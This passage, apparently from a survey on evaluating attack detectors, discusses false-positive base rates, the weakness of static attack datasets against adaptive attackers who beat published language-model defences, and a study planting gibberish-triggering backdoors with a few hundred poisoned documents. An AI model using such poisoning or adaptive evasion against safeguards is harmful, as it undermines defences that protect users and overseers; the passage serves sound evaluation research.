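The detector is the same in every row. A paper that tests it on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs could truthfully report 99% precision. In a service where one input in 10,000 is an attack, more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the input goes to a second, slower check, 10,000 false alarms per million inputs may be acceptable. If each alarm blocks a customer or wakes an engineer, people will soon switch the detector off.

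If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for even half of the alarms to be real. Few test sets are large enough to show that a detector is this good. A detector that makes no false alarms on n independent inputs could still have an actual false-positive rate as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% interval). JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests can therefore show, at best, that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm, and near-copies like those in AdvBench would provide less evidence than independent inputs.

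A general corpus is a useful source of ordinary inputs, since AG News alone has 120,000 training items that nobody has attacked. These inputs also have to resemble those a detector will receive in use. One detector that Liu and colleagues tested flagged 83% of clean text messages in a spam dataset, a failure that tests on news stories might not have revealed.

### Attacks written before the defence

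A dataset of attacks contains only those that people had thought of before it was published. The designers of a later defence can study those attacks, and even if they don't, the attacks weren't designed to beat that defence. A real attacker acts after the defence is in place, sees what it blocks and tries something different. When Nasr and colleagues attacked published language-model defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), most of the defences failed.

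Adding more items of the same kind to a dataset wouldn't have revealed this. If a filter blocks every prompt with a certain kind of odd character string, it will stop 500 such prompts as easily as 50, and the larger test only makes the result look more certain. A dataset can still supply the goals for an adaptive test, such as the requests a jailbreak should get answered, but the attacker has to write new prompts for each defence.

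### The case for general corpora

Despite these faults, the strongest reason to keep using ordinary datasets is that they make results comparable. RobustBench can rank defences only because everyone tests on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same limit on pixel changes. If each team collected its own images, a higher score could mean either a better defence or an easier test.

Low cost also makes research easier to check. Koch and colleagues note that when wealthy institutions pay to collect and label data for shared benchmarks, others can take part without paying for that work themselves. Morris and colleagues, for example, could repeat Jin and colleagues' adversarial training several times. Few groups could afford to repeat a result that depended on a large model and a panel of weapons experts.

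A full record of successful jailbreaks may contain instructions that nobody should circulate, but a poisoned set of film reviews gives nobody the means to do harm, so researchers can release everything another team needs to repeat the test. The exceptions mostly concern copyright, as with Books3.

A general corpus can also prove that a weakness exists, because one clear case is enough. If replacing "superb" with "grand" makes a classifier label a favourable review negative, the classifier has a fault, whatever its owner meant to use it for. Souly, Rando and colleagues showed that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, even though most attackers would have little use for gibberish. The same corpus provides much weaker support for a claim that a defence works, because that claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.
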